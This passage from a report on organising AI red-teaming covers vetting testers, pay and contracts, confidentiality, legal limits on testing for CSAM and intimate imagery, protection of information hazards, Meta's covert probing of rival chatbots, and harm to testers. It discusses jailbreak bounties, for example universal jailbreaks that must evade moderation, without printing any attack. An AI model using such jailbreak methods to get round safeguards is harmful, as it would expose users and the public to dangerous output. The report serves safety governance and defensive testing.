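The finding about criteria is weaker than it appears, because the useful evidence comes from only eight people. Fourteen interviewees did not report using human graders, so they had little reason to name a criterion. The finding also concerns people who grade outputs rather than people who attack models. The researchers searched two websites where academics and developers share datasets and papers, identified 107 suitable people, and invited 76, starting with those whose work had the most downloads and citations. The sample spans eight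 countries and includes an undergraduate and a high school student. Sixteen of those invited worked in industry and only three of them agreed, so the sample is better evidence of casual habits in academic research than of how large developers vet their testers. Still, a buyer who wants to rely on an academic dataset should ask who graded it and why the researchers thought those people were qualified.

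### Identity and credentials

Organisers check identity to keep out impostors, people they have already banned, and people who apply several times under different names. OpenAI's arrangements for cybersecurity are among the best documented. They mainly give defenders access to capabilities that ordinary accounts lack. They are not red-teaming contracts, but the company also has to decide whom to trust.

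OpenAI announced the scheme in February 2026, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. It began with automated identity verification, and in April the company added tiers for people willing to do more to prove they were defenders, as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals must now pass a government ID check and a "know your customer" check, the kind that banks use. Since 1 September, they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device. Members without one keep ChatGPT but lose the extra access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

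A passkey makes an account harder to steal, but it can't stop the owner from logging in for somebody else. An organiser also can't tell from a genuine passport what its holder plans to do. OpenAI acknowledges on its access form for Daybreak, a programme for vetted companies and security practitioners, that asking for identification and a professional use case won't prevent all misuse, and it relies on other safeguards too. Strict identity checks may also deter testers with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents or people hiding from abusive partners. For tests of a released product, an organiser could let a trusted charity confirm these testers' identities.

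Checking credentials protects a campaign from confident people who don't know the subject. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers a detailed public standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code, released in July 2025, as voluntary. The European Commission says its safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Companies that sign up commit to evaluation teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. The code gives three examples of a suitable qualification:

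- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk
- having designed a published evaluation method for that risk which is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or comparable experience if the field is new.

The third option matters because it lets in people who have never published anything. A hospital toxicologist or a police officer with three years in counter-terrorism could qualify. Someone whose expertise comes from being targeted by online manipulation probably could not, unless they had also worked on it professionally. The code mainly covers weapons, large-scale hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model, so its examples are a poor template for choosing people to test how a model handles racism or eating disorders.

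Credentials don't reliably show that an applicant is suited to red-teaming. A degree can be 20 years old or in the wrong branch of a subject, and somebody with a long publication list may not be able to think like an attacker. Applicants can also exaggerate, so the organiser should confirm important claims with the university, the employer or the professional register.

The think tank interface has called for an accreditation scheme for outside evaluators, overseen by the EU's AI Office, to ensure their competence, independence and integrity. This could save developers from each having to repeat the same checks. But if accreditation were slow or expensive, it might favour large firms over individual experts and community groups, who already tend to be left out of testing.

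### Trial tasks

A trial task tests a candidate's ability more directly than credentials do. OpenAI's published criteria for its Red Teaming Network don't include one. OpenAI asked for demonstrated expertise or experience, enthusiasm for AI safety and fluency in more than one language, and made technical ability optional. That may be enough for a network whose members can start with a few hours' work, but an organiser about to hire somebody for a month should probably set them a trial task first.

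A good trial has two parts. In the first, applicants grade some finished conversations using the real content policy and explain their decisions. In the second, they spend about an hour trying to make a released model break a harmless invented rule, such as a ban on revealing a made-up password, and then write up what happened. The write-ups are worth reading closely, because a tester who finds failures but can't describe them will take up a lot of the grading team's time.

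The grading part needs enough items to make passing by guesswork unlikely. If applicants label ten conversations as acceptable or not and need eight correct answers to pass, someone who guesses every time has about a 5% chance of passing. With 20 conversations and a pass mark of 16, the same proportion, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

Applicants may share a trial's answers or have a chatbot write their explanations, so it helps to change the items regularly and discuss one or two of them in a live call. If the "correct" labels reflect the views of three people in one office, the trial will reject applicants who see harms that those three missed, and these applicants may be the most useful. Reading the explanations as well as the scores reduces this risk. The organiser should also pay applicants for the trial, or those who can't afford to work for nothing will drop out.

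### Background and security checks

Background checks are meant to keep dangerous information and unreleased models away from people who would misuse them. They may cover criminal records, sanctions lists, references or past employment. Psychological screening is separate and is meant to protect the tester. A criminal record shows only what the authorities discovered, and the available records vary widely between countries. Checks can also exclude people whose past makes them useful, such as a former member of an extremist group who may recognise recruitment language that others would miss.

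How thoroughly the organiser vets a tester should depend on what the tester will be able to access. Somebody testing a released app sees only what the public can see, so a criminal record check may achieve little. A biologist working with a helpful-only model could obtain answers that no customer can get, which justifies much more care. The organiser should decide in advance what would disqualify an applicant, and consider offering less sensitive work to applicants they have doubts about instead of rejecting them.

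OpenAI vets applicants to its biology bounties fairly lightly, at least at the initial application. For the first bounty, launched in July 2025, it invited people from a vetted list of trusted biology red-teamers and reviewed new applications, asking newcomers for their name, affiliation and a brief track record. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry safety questions. OpenAI ran a similar bounty for GPT-5 that September, with the added condition that the attack must not set off its moderation. The April 2026 edition, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, reduced the ten questions to five.

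In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants still give their name, affiliation and experience, and successful ones sign a non-disclosure agreement. The announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI verifies these details. A lighter check is easier to defend here than for expert probing, because participants attack a chat product and must already have ChatGPT accounts. They mainly gain the test questions, permission to attack the product and the chance of a reward.

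Honest testers can also leak information by accident, for instance through an infected laptop or a shared cloud folder. Under the EU code, outside evaluators therefore need suitable information security. For an individual expert, the simplest solution is often for the developer to lend them a computer or keep all the work inside a controlled online system.

### Conflicts of interest and early access

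A conflict of interest can bias a tester's findings in either direction. A tester who owns shares in the developer, or hopes to work there, may play down a serious failure. One who works for a competitor, or sells a product that fixes the problem, may exaggerate the failure. Competitors also want to know what a new model can do.

Early access to a model may give red-teamers an unfair advantage, because they often have research or business interests of their own. A researcher can plan a paper weeks before other groups know that the model exists, and a start-up founder can redesign a product around an ability that customers haven't heard of. Ahmad and colleagues call this problem "picking early winners" and say that it needs attention, but they don't propose a remedy.

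OpenAI's criteria for its network include having no conflicts of interest. Taken literally, this would exclude many of the best candidates, because leading experts usually have employers, grants, patents or clients. A more workable rule is to ask everyone for a written list of their interests, exclude people only where a conflict bears on the question being tested, and publish a summary of these interests with the results. This rule fails when testers don't disclose an interest or don't recognise it as one, which may happen with an unpaid seat on an advisory board. The contract can also forbid testers to use what they learn for other purposes until the model is released.

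Rotating testers helps share the advantage. OpenAI told applicants to its network that it would emphasise new perspectives in later campaigns. But new testers take time to learn the work, and a developer that controls the rotation can also drop testers it considers too critical. A reviewer should ask who decides which testers return.

The EU code sets a stricter standard for independent evaluators. They must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and must reach their conclusions free from its control. A fee for one evaluation presumably doesn't breach this standard, since the code expects developers to appoint the evaluators. A small firm that earned most of its income from one developer would find it much harder to claim independence.

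Companies that have signed the code can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and fail to find anybody qualified. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Similarly, interface wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption after an unsuccessful four-week search. A developer could exploit this kind of exemption by making the work unattractive, with low pay or severe restrictions on publishing, and then reporting that nobody suitable had applied. A reviewer would need to see the terms on offer to judge whether a search was genuine.

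### Pay, contract status and risk

How a developer pays its testers affects what they look for.

| Payment | What it encourages | Who bears the cost if the tester finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| By the hour or project | A thorough search, including of areas that turn out to be safe | The developer |
| Per accepted finding | Many small or similar reports, and carrying on when tired or upset | The tester |
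| A prize for a set goal | Intense effort on one narrow target | The tester |
| Credits, contacts or reputation | Staying on good terms with the developer | The tester |

OpenAI paid members of its network for their time on projects, but in its biology bounties of 2025 and April 2026 the main prize was for the first success. A second team with an equally good attack would be rewarded only at OpenAI's discretion. A biologist who spends 40 hours on a 1% chance of winning $50,000 has an expected reward of $500, or $12.50 an hour. Such a bounty suits people who enjoy the challenge or have a salary from elsewhere. It is a poor way to pay for routine testing, where a careful search is useful even if it finds no failures.

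A contract should also state whether the tester is an employee or a contractor. In many countries employees have sick pay and cover for work-related illness, while contractors must arrange their own. The difference could be serious for a tester who becomes ill after the project ends.

Gillespie and colleagues argue that these arrangements deserve as much study as the technical methods. They point out that people usually describe red-teaming as an activity, which makes it easy to forget the workers who do it. They also argue that outsourcing to save money leaves workers with worse conditions and little prospect of a career. Companies don't necessarily reward their own employees for knowing about languages, history or culture, and may rely unfairly on staff from minorities to fill gaps in their colleagues' knowledge. Volunteers can offer more varied perspectives, but depend on the developer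 for access to the model and on its goodwill for any improvements.

This argument plausibly bears on the quality of the results. A worker who can lose the next contract for complaining is less likely to report that the instructions make no sense, that the content policy misses a harm, or that the hourly target leaves no time to think. Gillespie and colleagues don't measure this effect, and a well-run vendor might treat its staff better than a careless developer does. A client can find out how a vendor treats its staff by asking how many people will do the work, in which countries, under what kind of contract and at what rate, and then speaking to a few of them without a manager present.

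The contract also needs to settle who bears the other risks. One of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees said that OpenAI had banned his lab from its API after flagging it for violating the usage terms. The lab's red-teaming had required it to generate harmful content. An invited tester should get written authorisation, named accounts that the developer has exempted from automatic bans, and a contact who can restore access. The developer's authorisation doesn't make every kind of test legal, so the contract should also state which material is off limits and who pays for legal advice if a tester comes across it by accident.

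Time is also worth negotiating. The EU code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods, but Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra.

### What confidentiality forbids

Developers use confidentiality agreements to stop testers from publishing a working attack before there is a fix, or from revealing an unreleased product to competitors. In OpenAI's biology bounties of 2025 and April 2026, the agreement covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications. OpenAI warned applicants to its Red Teaming Network that some work might stay confidential indefinitely, but said membership would not in itself prevent them from publishing their research.

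A confidentiality agreement is a weaker security measure than it looks. It deters people who have something to lose, but the developer may learn of a breach only after the information has spread, and suing somebody in another country is slow and expensive. An agreement therefore can't make up for giving too many people access.

Very broad confidentiality terms also cause problems for honest testers. A ban on discussing any prompt, output or communication could, if read literally, stop a tester from describing a disturbing session to a therapist or warning another developer whose model has the same weakness. Gillespie and colleagues note that non-disclosure agreements have historically prevented workers from speaking up about working conditions. Indefinite secrecy makes it harder for testers to prove their experience to future clients.

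Narrower terms can protect the developer almost as well. An agreement can keep the details of an attack secret while allowing testers to say that they took part, what they earned and how the organisers treated them. It can let them speak freely to doctors, therapists, lawyers, unions and public authorities. It can also set a date after which they may publish, which the developer can extend only by explaining why the weakness is still dangerous. The developer should send this agreement with the invitation, because a tester who first sees it on the day the work begins has little chance to negotiate.

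The EU code includes some protection for people who tell the authorities about serious risks from a company's models. It gives not retaliating against them as an example of a healthy attitude to risk, provided they acquired the information through work for the company and have reasonable grounds to believe it is true. The wording seems broad enough to include contractors. But it is only an example in a voluntary code, so testers who want that protection should ask for it in their own contracts.

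## Working lawfully with illegal and dangerous material

A developer can authorize a specialist to attack its model, but not to commit a crime. This hardly matters for most harms, because a tester can ask for something the content policy forbids, read the reply and record it without breaking the law. A successful test for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), however, produces an image that is criminal to make or keep in many countries, even when the aim is to make a product safer. The tester may therefore break the law by generating the image, and again by saving it as evidence.

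Sexual images of real adults who haven't consented raise a similar problem, as does some violent pornography. By contrast, specialists can usually read weapon-making instructions lawfully, and the main danger is that the instructions spread. Planners need to sort a campaign's topics by these risks before testing starts, because some require a lawyer and others mainly require tight control of information.

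### Testing for CSAM in the United States

Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes a proposal from Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. She wants Congress to create a safe harbour, which would legally protect people who act in good faith and follow set conditions. Technology companies could then red-team their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. Many AI-generated abuse images come from open-source models trained on data that included pictures of real abuse. Mainstream products, which tens of millions of people use every day, can also produce them, perhaps inadvertently.

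Pfefferkorn made the case again in the New York Times in January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she argues that current laws don't adequately protect well-meaning testers or distinguish them from malicious users, and that this frightens companies away from testing.

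US law also distinguishes between kinds of synthetic images, and Lawfare, a legal publication, interviewed Pfefferkorn about which are legal. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on virtual images made without any real child, because it covered too much protected speech. Obscene images, and images that use a real child's face, can still be illegal. These distinctions are little help to a tester, who can't know in advance which kind of image a model will produce.

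Offenders could abuse a safe harbour by claiming they were only testing. Congress could reduce that risk by protecting only registered organisations and requiring them to log each test beforehand, though this would probably exclude independent researchers. According to Newser, Pfefferkorn compares the situation with cybersecurity, where the Justice Department began protecting good-faith researchers in 2022, only after major hacks by Russian adversaries. That protection is a policy about whom federal prosecutors will charge. A later administration could withdraw it, and it doesn't bind the states, so a similar policy on CSAM would give testers less security than a statute.

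### The UK's authorised testers

The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet confirms that creating, possessing or distributing CSAM is illegal in the UK even if an AI system made it. In November 2025 the government proposed letting approved organisations test models anyway. The Home Office acknowledged in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies were "legally blocked" or faced "significant legal risk" if they tested whether a model could produce CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. Developers therefore couldn't tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked.

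The bill already contained a narrower power to authorise tests for CSAM. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister responsible for the amendments, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that the new version would also cover extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images, and other forms of child abuse such as advice on grooming.

The bill became law as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026. Under its commencement rules, the sections on testing took effect on 29 June. They let the Secretary of State create a defence through regulations, which Parliament must approve, and authorise particular people or organisations to use it. A company's legal position stays the same until the regulations are in force and the company is authorised.

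The government can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees to recover its costs, and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. It wanted the power to create this offence in case an authorised tester substantially failed to follow the safety conditions. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the government also planned a group of experts to keep sensitive data secure, prevent leaks of illegal content and support the researchers' wellbeing.

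The possible testers named in the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* are AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse images online and works to get them removed. The IWF had recorded 426 AI-related reports in 2025, up from 199 the year before. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the plan but wanted testing to be mandatory. A voluntary scheme will probably attract companies that already take the problem seriously, and may charge them for taking part. But mandatory testing would greatly increase the number of people who create and handle this material, and many small developers couldn't do so safely.

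The Act also creates an offence of adapting, possessing or supplying a model optimised to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The government says the offence is aimed at offenders and won't criminalise AI developers. But a safety team that retrained an open model to see how easily an offender could make it produce CSAM would be creating a banned model, so it should get an authorisation first.

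Text can be illegal too. Possessing advice on sexually abusing children is already an offence, and the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends this to advice on creating abuse images. The extension was not yet in force in August 2026, but the original offence could already apply to a chatbot's written reply. In the hypothetical self-harm campaign described earlier, some testers use accounts registered to teenagers. Their instructions should tell them to end any conversation that turns sexual, and not to test how far the chatbot will go.

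### The EU ban from December 2026

The European Union regulates the AI systems themselves. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains that, from 2 December 2026, nobody may sell, put into service or use an AI system that creates or manipulates CSAM or non-consensual intimate material. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the second category covers realistic images of identifiable people, including those made by "nudifier" apps, which remove clothes from people in photographs.

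The ban covers products designed for this purpose. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, it also covers systems for which such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, if the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. A general-purpose image generator could meet that description. A provider that has never tested its safeguards will struggle to show that they are adequate, so the ban gives companies a strong reason to red-team.

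Repetition also matters because one bad image might be a fluke, while an output that appears in eight out of 20 attempts is clearly reproducible. Testers can gather this evidence for many harms, but for CSAM, each repetition could be another crime. The EU's AI Act generally exempts testing before a system goes on the market, provided it complies with other EU law, but the exemption does not override national criminal law. A developer may therefore have to show that its safeguards work without running the most direct test of them.

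The regulation's definition of manipulation also matters to teams that test photo editors. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an edit doesn't count as manipulation if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor changes the nature of any sexual activity shown. A tool that replaces the sky in a beach photograph is therefore outside the ban.

### What teams can test instead

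The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works on child safety, sets out principles for this kind of testing in *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*. It advises teams to stay within the law while reflecting how offenders really try to misuse a system. In practice these aims conflict, and lawful substitutes are somewhat less realistic.

A team can test the component concepts separately, checking whether an image generator will produce sexual images of adults and whether it will produce ordinary pictures of children. If the generator does both, the developer should assume it might be able to combine them. The developer can act on that assumption without testing it, for instance by removing sexual images from the training data or blocking them in the product. But the method can't show how often the safeguards would stop the combination. It may raise a false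 alarm about a model that reliably refuses to combine the two, and acceptable results on both components don't prove the complete product is safe.

Text-only probes test whether a system recognises and declines a prohibited request. In a product built like DALL-E 3, the team can disconnect the image generator and check only whether the language model refuses, so no image is created even if the safeguard fails. If the system refuses 300 independent probes in a row, its true failure rate on similar requests is probably below about 1%. These probes don't show what the image generator would do if a request got through, or how the system would handle an uploaded picture. The team also needs legal advice on the wording of the probes, since in the UK even asking for a fake intimate image of an adult can be an offence.

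Hash matching compares the digital fingerprint of a file with those of known illegal files. Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* notes that platforms can use it to block such files without anyone having to view them. A developer can run the same check on its training data and on the output of its tests. A newly generated image has no entry in the database, so a clean result is weak evidence about what a model can create. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, plans to require certain services to also use automated tools that look for previously unknown material. Those tools estimate what an image shows, and they miss some illegal images and flag some legal ones.

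Child-protection bodies can do some work that developers can't. An organisation with legal authority to hold abuse images could run a developer's detection software on them inside its own secure system and send back only the error rates. Its analysts can also tell the developer how offenders behave, which is hard to learn safely otherwise. However, permission to examine existing images doesn't necessarily include permission to generate new ones, so this arrangement may test the detector but not the image generator. The developer also can't inspect individual mistakes, which makes them harder to fix.

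Intimate images of adults are easier to test because consent changes the legal position. A company can hire adult models who agree in writing to let the team try to alter their photographs, and the team can delete the results afterwards. The team still won't know how the product handles images of a celebrity whose face it has learned, or a photo taken from a stranger's social media page.

### When illegal material appears by accident

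Even a careful campaign can produce illegal material, so testers need instructions for handling it before the first session. They should stop, leave the conversation as it is, and contact a named person with legal responsibility. They should not take a screenshot, forward the image or ask a colleague for a second opinion, because each creates another copy or viewer. Their report to that person needs only the time, the account, the model version and a short written description.

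The legal contact then decides what to preserve, what to delete and whom to tell, which differs by country. In the US, online services must report apparent CSAM that they become aware of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, so a tester who deletes an image without telling anyone may be destroying evidence that the company needs. A campaign should have legal advice for every country where its testers work. The tester may also need support afterwards, and shouldn't have to explain the image to a manager to get it.

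### Dangerous technical knowledge

An information hazard is true information that could help someone do harm if it spread. A finding from a biology or hacking campaign can contain two, the dangerous answer and the jailbreak that produced it. The jailbreak becomes much less useful once the developer fixes the weakness, although it may still work on another company's model. An accurate answer about a pathogen remains dangerous even if every developer fixes its models.

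The simplest protection is to let people see only what their job requires.

| Person | Needs to see | Can usually do without |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Instructions and their own conversations | Other testers' successful attacks |
| Specialist grader | The request and the full answer | Answers outside their own field |
| Engineer who repairs the safeguards | The attack, and which safeguards failed | The technical details of the answer |
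| Manager who decides on release | Severity, number of attempts, state of the repair | The attack and the answer |
| Public | The kind of risk, how the team tested it, the overall result | The attack and the answer |

Under these restrictions, testers who can't see one another's attacks will waste time rediscovering them, and an engineer who never sees an answer may misunderstand why it was dangerous. The extra secrecy isn't worth the trouble for advice on shoplifting, but it probably is for biological weapons, provided that one or two campaign leads can see everything and notice when separate findings are related.

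Secure storage often fails because people forget how many copies exist. A conversation may end up in a backup, a chat message, a meeting transcript or the records of an outside company that supplies the automated grader. A controlled online system prevents this only if it has individual logins, no downloads and a record of who opened each file. The organiser should also set a deletion date. To repeat a test later, the team needs the prompt and a rule for judging the reply, but it seldom needs the original dangerous answer. A sensible compromise is to keep one encrypted copy of the answer until the release decision and any outside review are over, then delete it.

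A subject specialist should redact the reports, because someone without the relevant knowledge may remove an alarming chemical name but leave in the dull detail about temperature that makes a procedure work. The specialist should note what kind of information is missing and roughly how much, so that readers don't mistake a serious finding for a vague one. One person should also read all the reports the team plans to release, because two harmless extracts can become harmful when combined.

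Disclosure usually begins with the developer of the affected model. If the attack is likely to work on other models, their developers need to know too, and a government institute can help to inform them. Publication can follow once the repairs are in place, and it doesn't have to include the attack. For example, OpenAI revealed that UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 and said what it unlocked, but didn't publish the jailbreak itself.

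Secrecy also makes it easy for a developer to hide an embarrassing result by calling it hazardous. The developer can reassure outsiders by letting a few independent specialists read the full record and publish their own view of how severe the findings are. In some fields, specialists need their own legal advice. In the UK it is an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist, and export rules in many countries can apply to emailing technical weapons data to a colleague abroad.

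### Meta's tests of rival chatbots

In 2026 WIRED described a project that combined several of these problems. Meta called it Cannes, and the contractor Covalen ran it. Hundreds of workers opened accounts with false birthdates, posed as under-18s, and sent prompts and images to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI. They copied the replies into spreadsheets. According to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*, the work continued until at least 21 April 2026, and none of the three companies knew about it.

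The prompts concerned suicide, sex, drugs and eating disorders, among other subjects. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* reports that the contractors sent more than 45,000 in a single round in August 2025. Split equally among 300 people, that would be more than 150 each. Meta defended the project as routine safety benchmarking, according to eWeek's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*.

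Meta's defence has some merit. A fair comparison requires sending the same prompts to every product, and a company that knew about the test might treat the accounts differently. Common Sense Media's researchers also posed as teenagers when they tested mental health apps, but they published their findings, so parents and the apps' makers could act on them. Unless Meta later told OpenAI, Google and Character.AI about the failures it found, those companies couldn't fix them, and the project did little for the children using their chatbots.

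The workers had good reason to worry about generating something illegal. A sexual prompt from an account that claims to belong to a child may produce a reply or image that sexualises a child. In some countries, a worker who requests such a reply and pastes it into a spreadsheet could be committing an offence. If the spreadsheet is shared, everyone with access to it may then have a copy too. Neither Meta nor Covalen could authorise tests of another company's system or grant immunity from prosecution.

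Thousands of staged crises could also have affected real users, because fake cases take up the time of any staff who review conversations in which a child seems to be in danger. Companies can avoid much of this by agreeing to test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. They lose the element of surprise, but they can agree in advance on legal limits, special accounts and how to report failures.

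### Terms of service and research exemptions

Company rules restrict independent researchers even when they have no commercial motive. A usage policy sets out what people may do with an AI system, and the terms of service make it legally binding. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains that a company can respond to violations by closing accounts or taking legal action. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* points out that company policies don't let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security.

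These rules can distort what the public learns. If only people with the developer's permission can test safely, the developer can avoid its harshest critics by refusing them permission, without having to reject any findings. Researchers who go ahead without permission may lose their accounts halfway through a study, which leaves their results incomplete and hard to repeat.

In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour for outside evaluation. The accompanying paper proposed that developers promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research. Researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software already had voluntary company protections, established ways to report what they found, and some protection from the Justice Department, but AI safety researchers lacked comparable protection.

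Companies reasonably object that an attacker can also claim to be a researcher. They could address this by judging conduct, such as whether the person reported the flaw privately, left other users' data alone and waited for a fix before publishing. An outside body could rule on disputed cases.

US copyright law has become slightly less of an obstacle. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans breaking the technical locks that protect copyrighted works, and researchers feared it might apply to red-teaming. In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomes the Copyright Office's clarification that techniques for researching AI trustworthiness don't violate that section. The clarification doesn't affect a company's right to enforce its own terms.

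If testers' accounts are banned during a test of a released product, the ban may show that the developer's monitoring works, so testers should record what they had done and how long the developer took to react. Accounts exempt from bans can't provide this evidence, so an invited team could use them for most of its work and a few ordinary accounts to test the monitoring, with the developer's written promise to restore the ordinary ones afterwards.

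An AI company's research exemption covers only the company's own rights, so it can't protect someone who generates CSAM from prosecution. An authorisation from the UK government wouldn't oblige a company to keep that person's account open. An outside team that wants to test a released image generator for illegal content may need both the exemption and the authorisation, and should have them in writing before it sends the first prompt.

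## What the work does to the people who do it

Testers with full written permission still have to read what the model produces, often after spending an hour persuading it. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) quote Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who had done this work and wrote in the Boston Globe that it takes "a deep emotional toll". Anthropic's early crowdworkers, though, mostly enjoyed it. Few researchers have studied red-teamers' health directly, so much of the discussion relies on comparisons with soldiers, content moderators and other workers. Organisers deciding how much to worry have to judge how good those comparisons are.

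### How the harm could come about

Repeated exposure to disturbing material is the most familiar explanation. People can learn fear by watching bad things happen to others, which helps if it teaches them to avoid a dangerous junction, but not if images of a stranger's injuries keep coming back at night. According to the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, repeatedly seeing such material on a screen can lead to post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) if the viewing is part of someone's job. However, most people who go through a potentially traumatic event don't develop PTSD. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 4% do, and adds that fear learned at second hand is generally less likely to cause lasting illness than a direct physical threat.

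Role-play may add to the effect of exposure. A tester checking whether a chatbot will write propaganda for a racist group may have to study how the group's members talk and then make the request in their voice. Testers also play victims, as Meta's contractors did when they posed as teenagers in crisis.

Moral injury is lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own morals. It doesn't depend on fear, so a tester who never felt threatened may still be ashamed of having thought of the request that worked. Pendse and colleagues also mention an older theory that people feel guilty or anxious when they see a gap between who they are and who they think they ought to be.

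Confidentiality can make all of this worse by isolating people. Germany's development agency, GIZ (2026), reports that non-disclosure agreements routinely stop data workers from reporting harm or seeking redress. In a survey of 166 content moderators, Gauthier and colleagues found that those who had told fewer people about their work had more severe depression. The same was true of PTSD symptoms among the 90 who had experienced trauma. Talking may have helped, or people who were already unwell may have withdrawn from their friends.

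These explanations imply different protections. Blurring an image reduces exposure, but it does little to help someone who feels guilty about requesting the image.

### Whether producing the material is worse than viewing it

Pendse and colleagues call red-teaming "interactional labour" because testers imagine a harmful person, act as that person, record the model's responses, and start again. They argue that this active role carries its own psychological risks, and support this with three comparisons.

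Their first comparison is with US veterans. Several studies found more PTSD symptoms among those who had killed someone in war, even after accounting for demographic differences and exposure to violence. This suggests that taking part in violence can do harm beyond that of witnessing it. But killing is irreversible and soldiers are often in danger themselves, whereas a tester's request injures nobody directly. The studies therefore can't show whether red-teaming has a similar effect, or how large it would be.

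Slaughterhouse workers have PTSD symptoms, intrusive thoughts, and higher rates of depression and anxiety, which Pendse and colleagues link to killing animals. This comparison with red-teaming is weaker because the animals really die, and because the work is often badly paid and physically dangerous, which could explain some of the distress. Like outsourced red-teamers, though, slaughterhouse workers do the work all day for a wage rather than once in an emergency.

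The closest comparison is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment. Participants gave a virtual woman increasingly strong electric shocks whenever she made a mistake in a word-memory task. They knew she wasn't real, but still showed physical and behavioural signs of stress. Stress also rose when she communicated only by text, but less than when participants could see and hear her. So knowing that nobody is being hurt doesn't fully prevent a reaction, and text may be easier to bear than pictures or speech. However, stress during an unpleasant task is normal, and measuring it during the session can't show whether anyone was still upset a month later. Red-teamers also know that their work is meant to protect people, which might reduce guilt.

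Together, the comparisons make it plausible that producing harmful material affects people differently from viewing it. They don't show that red-teaming is more harmful than moderation, because none of them compares the two. A fairer test would have one group write attacks and another read the resulting conversations, then compare how both groups felt over the following months.

### What red-teamers reported in 2023

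Some direct evidence comes from Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*. Between June and August 2023 they surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or did red-teaming, and interviewed 22. They found participants through contacts at technology companies and their vendors, and through referrals. Only nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did red-teaming. Five of the nine and six of the seven also did other content work, so it's hard to tell which job caused their symptoms.

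Eight of the nine red-teamers dealt with hate speech, and eight with self-harm. But they spent less time on such material than their colleagues did, with a median of 15 hours a week and an hour and a half at a stretch. In the whole sample, 61% spent 30 to 40 hours a week reviewing or generating content, and the median stretch was three and a half hours.

The 67 respondents had fairly mild symptoms on average. They rated their sleep at 3.46 out of 5, between "fair" and "good". Nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare, at 2.56 on a seven-point scale. People with more weekly exposure slept worse, with a correlation of 0.36 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Worse sleep was more strongly correlated with hours at a stretch, at 0.43, so differences in those hours could account for about 18% of the variation in sleep. The survey can't show that the work caused the bad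 sleep.

Averages can hide people who are badly affected, and some comments were much darker than the averages suggest. One interviewee described immersing themselves in white supremacist blogs to learn how the writers used language, then bringing what they learned back to the team. A survey respondent wrote of scarring their brain for money. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the better people were at getting a model to produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves.

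Another red-teamer preferred to work from a prepared list of prompts, because it was reassuring not to have come up with them. Although this is only one person's remark, it supports the argument about interactional labour, since the tester would still have to read the replies but felt less responsible for the requests.

In the second phase of the study, 14 content workers discussed the problems the researchers had identified. Psychological and physical symptoms were among the six problems they most strongly agreed were real, while moral injury was among the three with the least agreement. Only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester, so the weaker agreement on moral injury may mean that it matters less to moderators and labellers than to red-teamers. Alternatively, the participants may not have recognised their experience in the term "moral injury".

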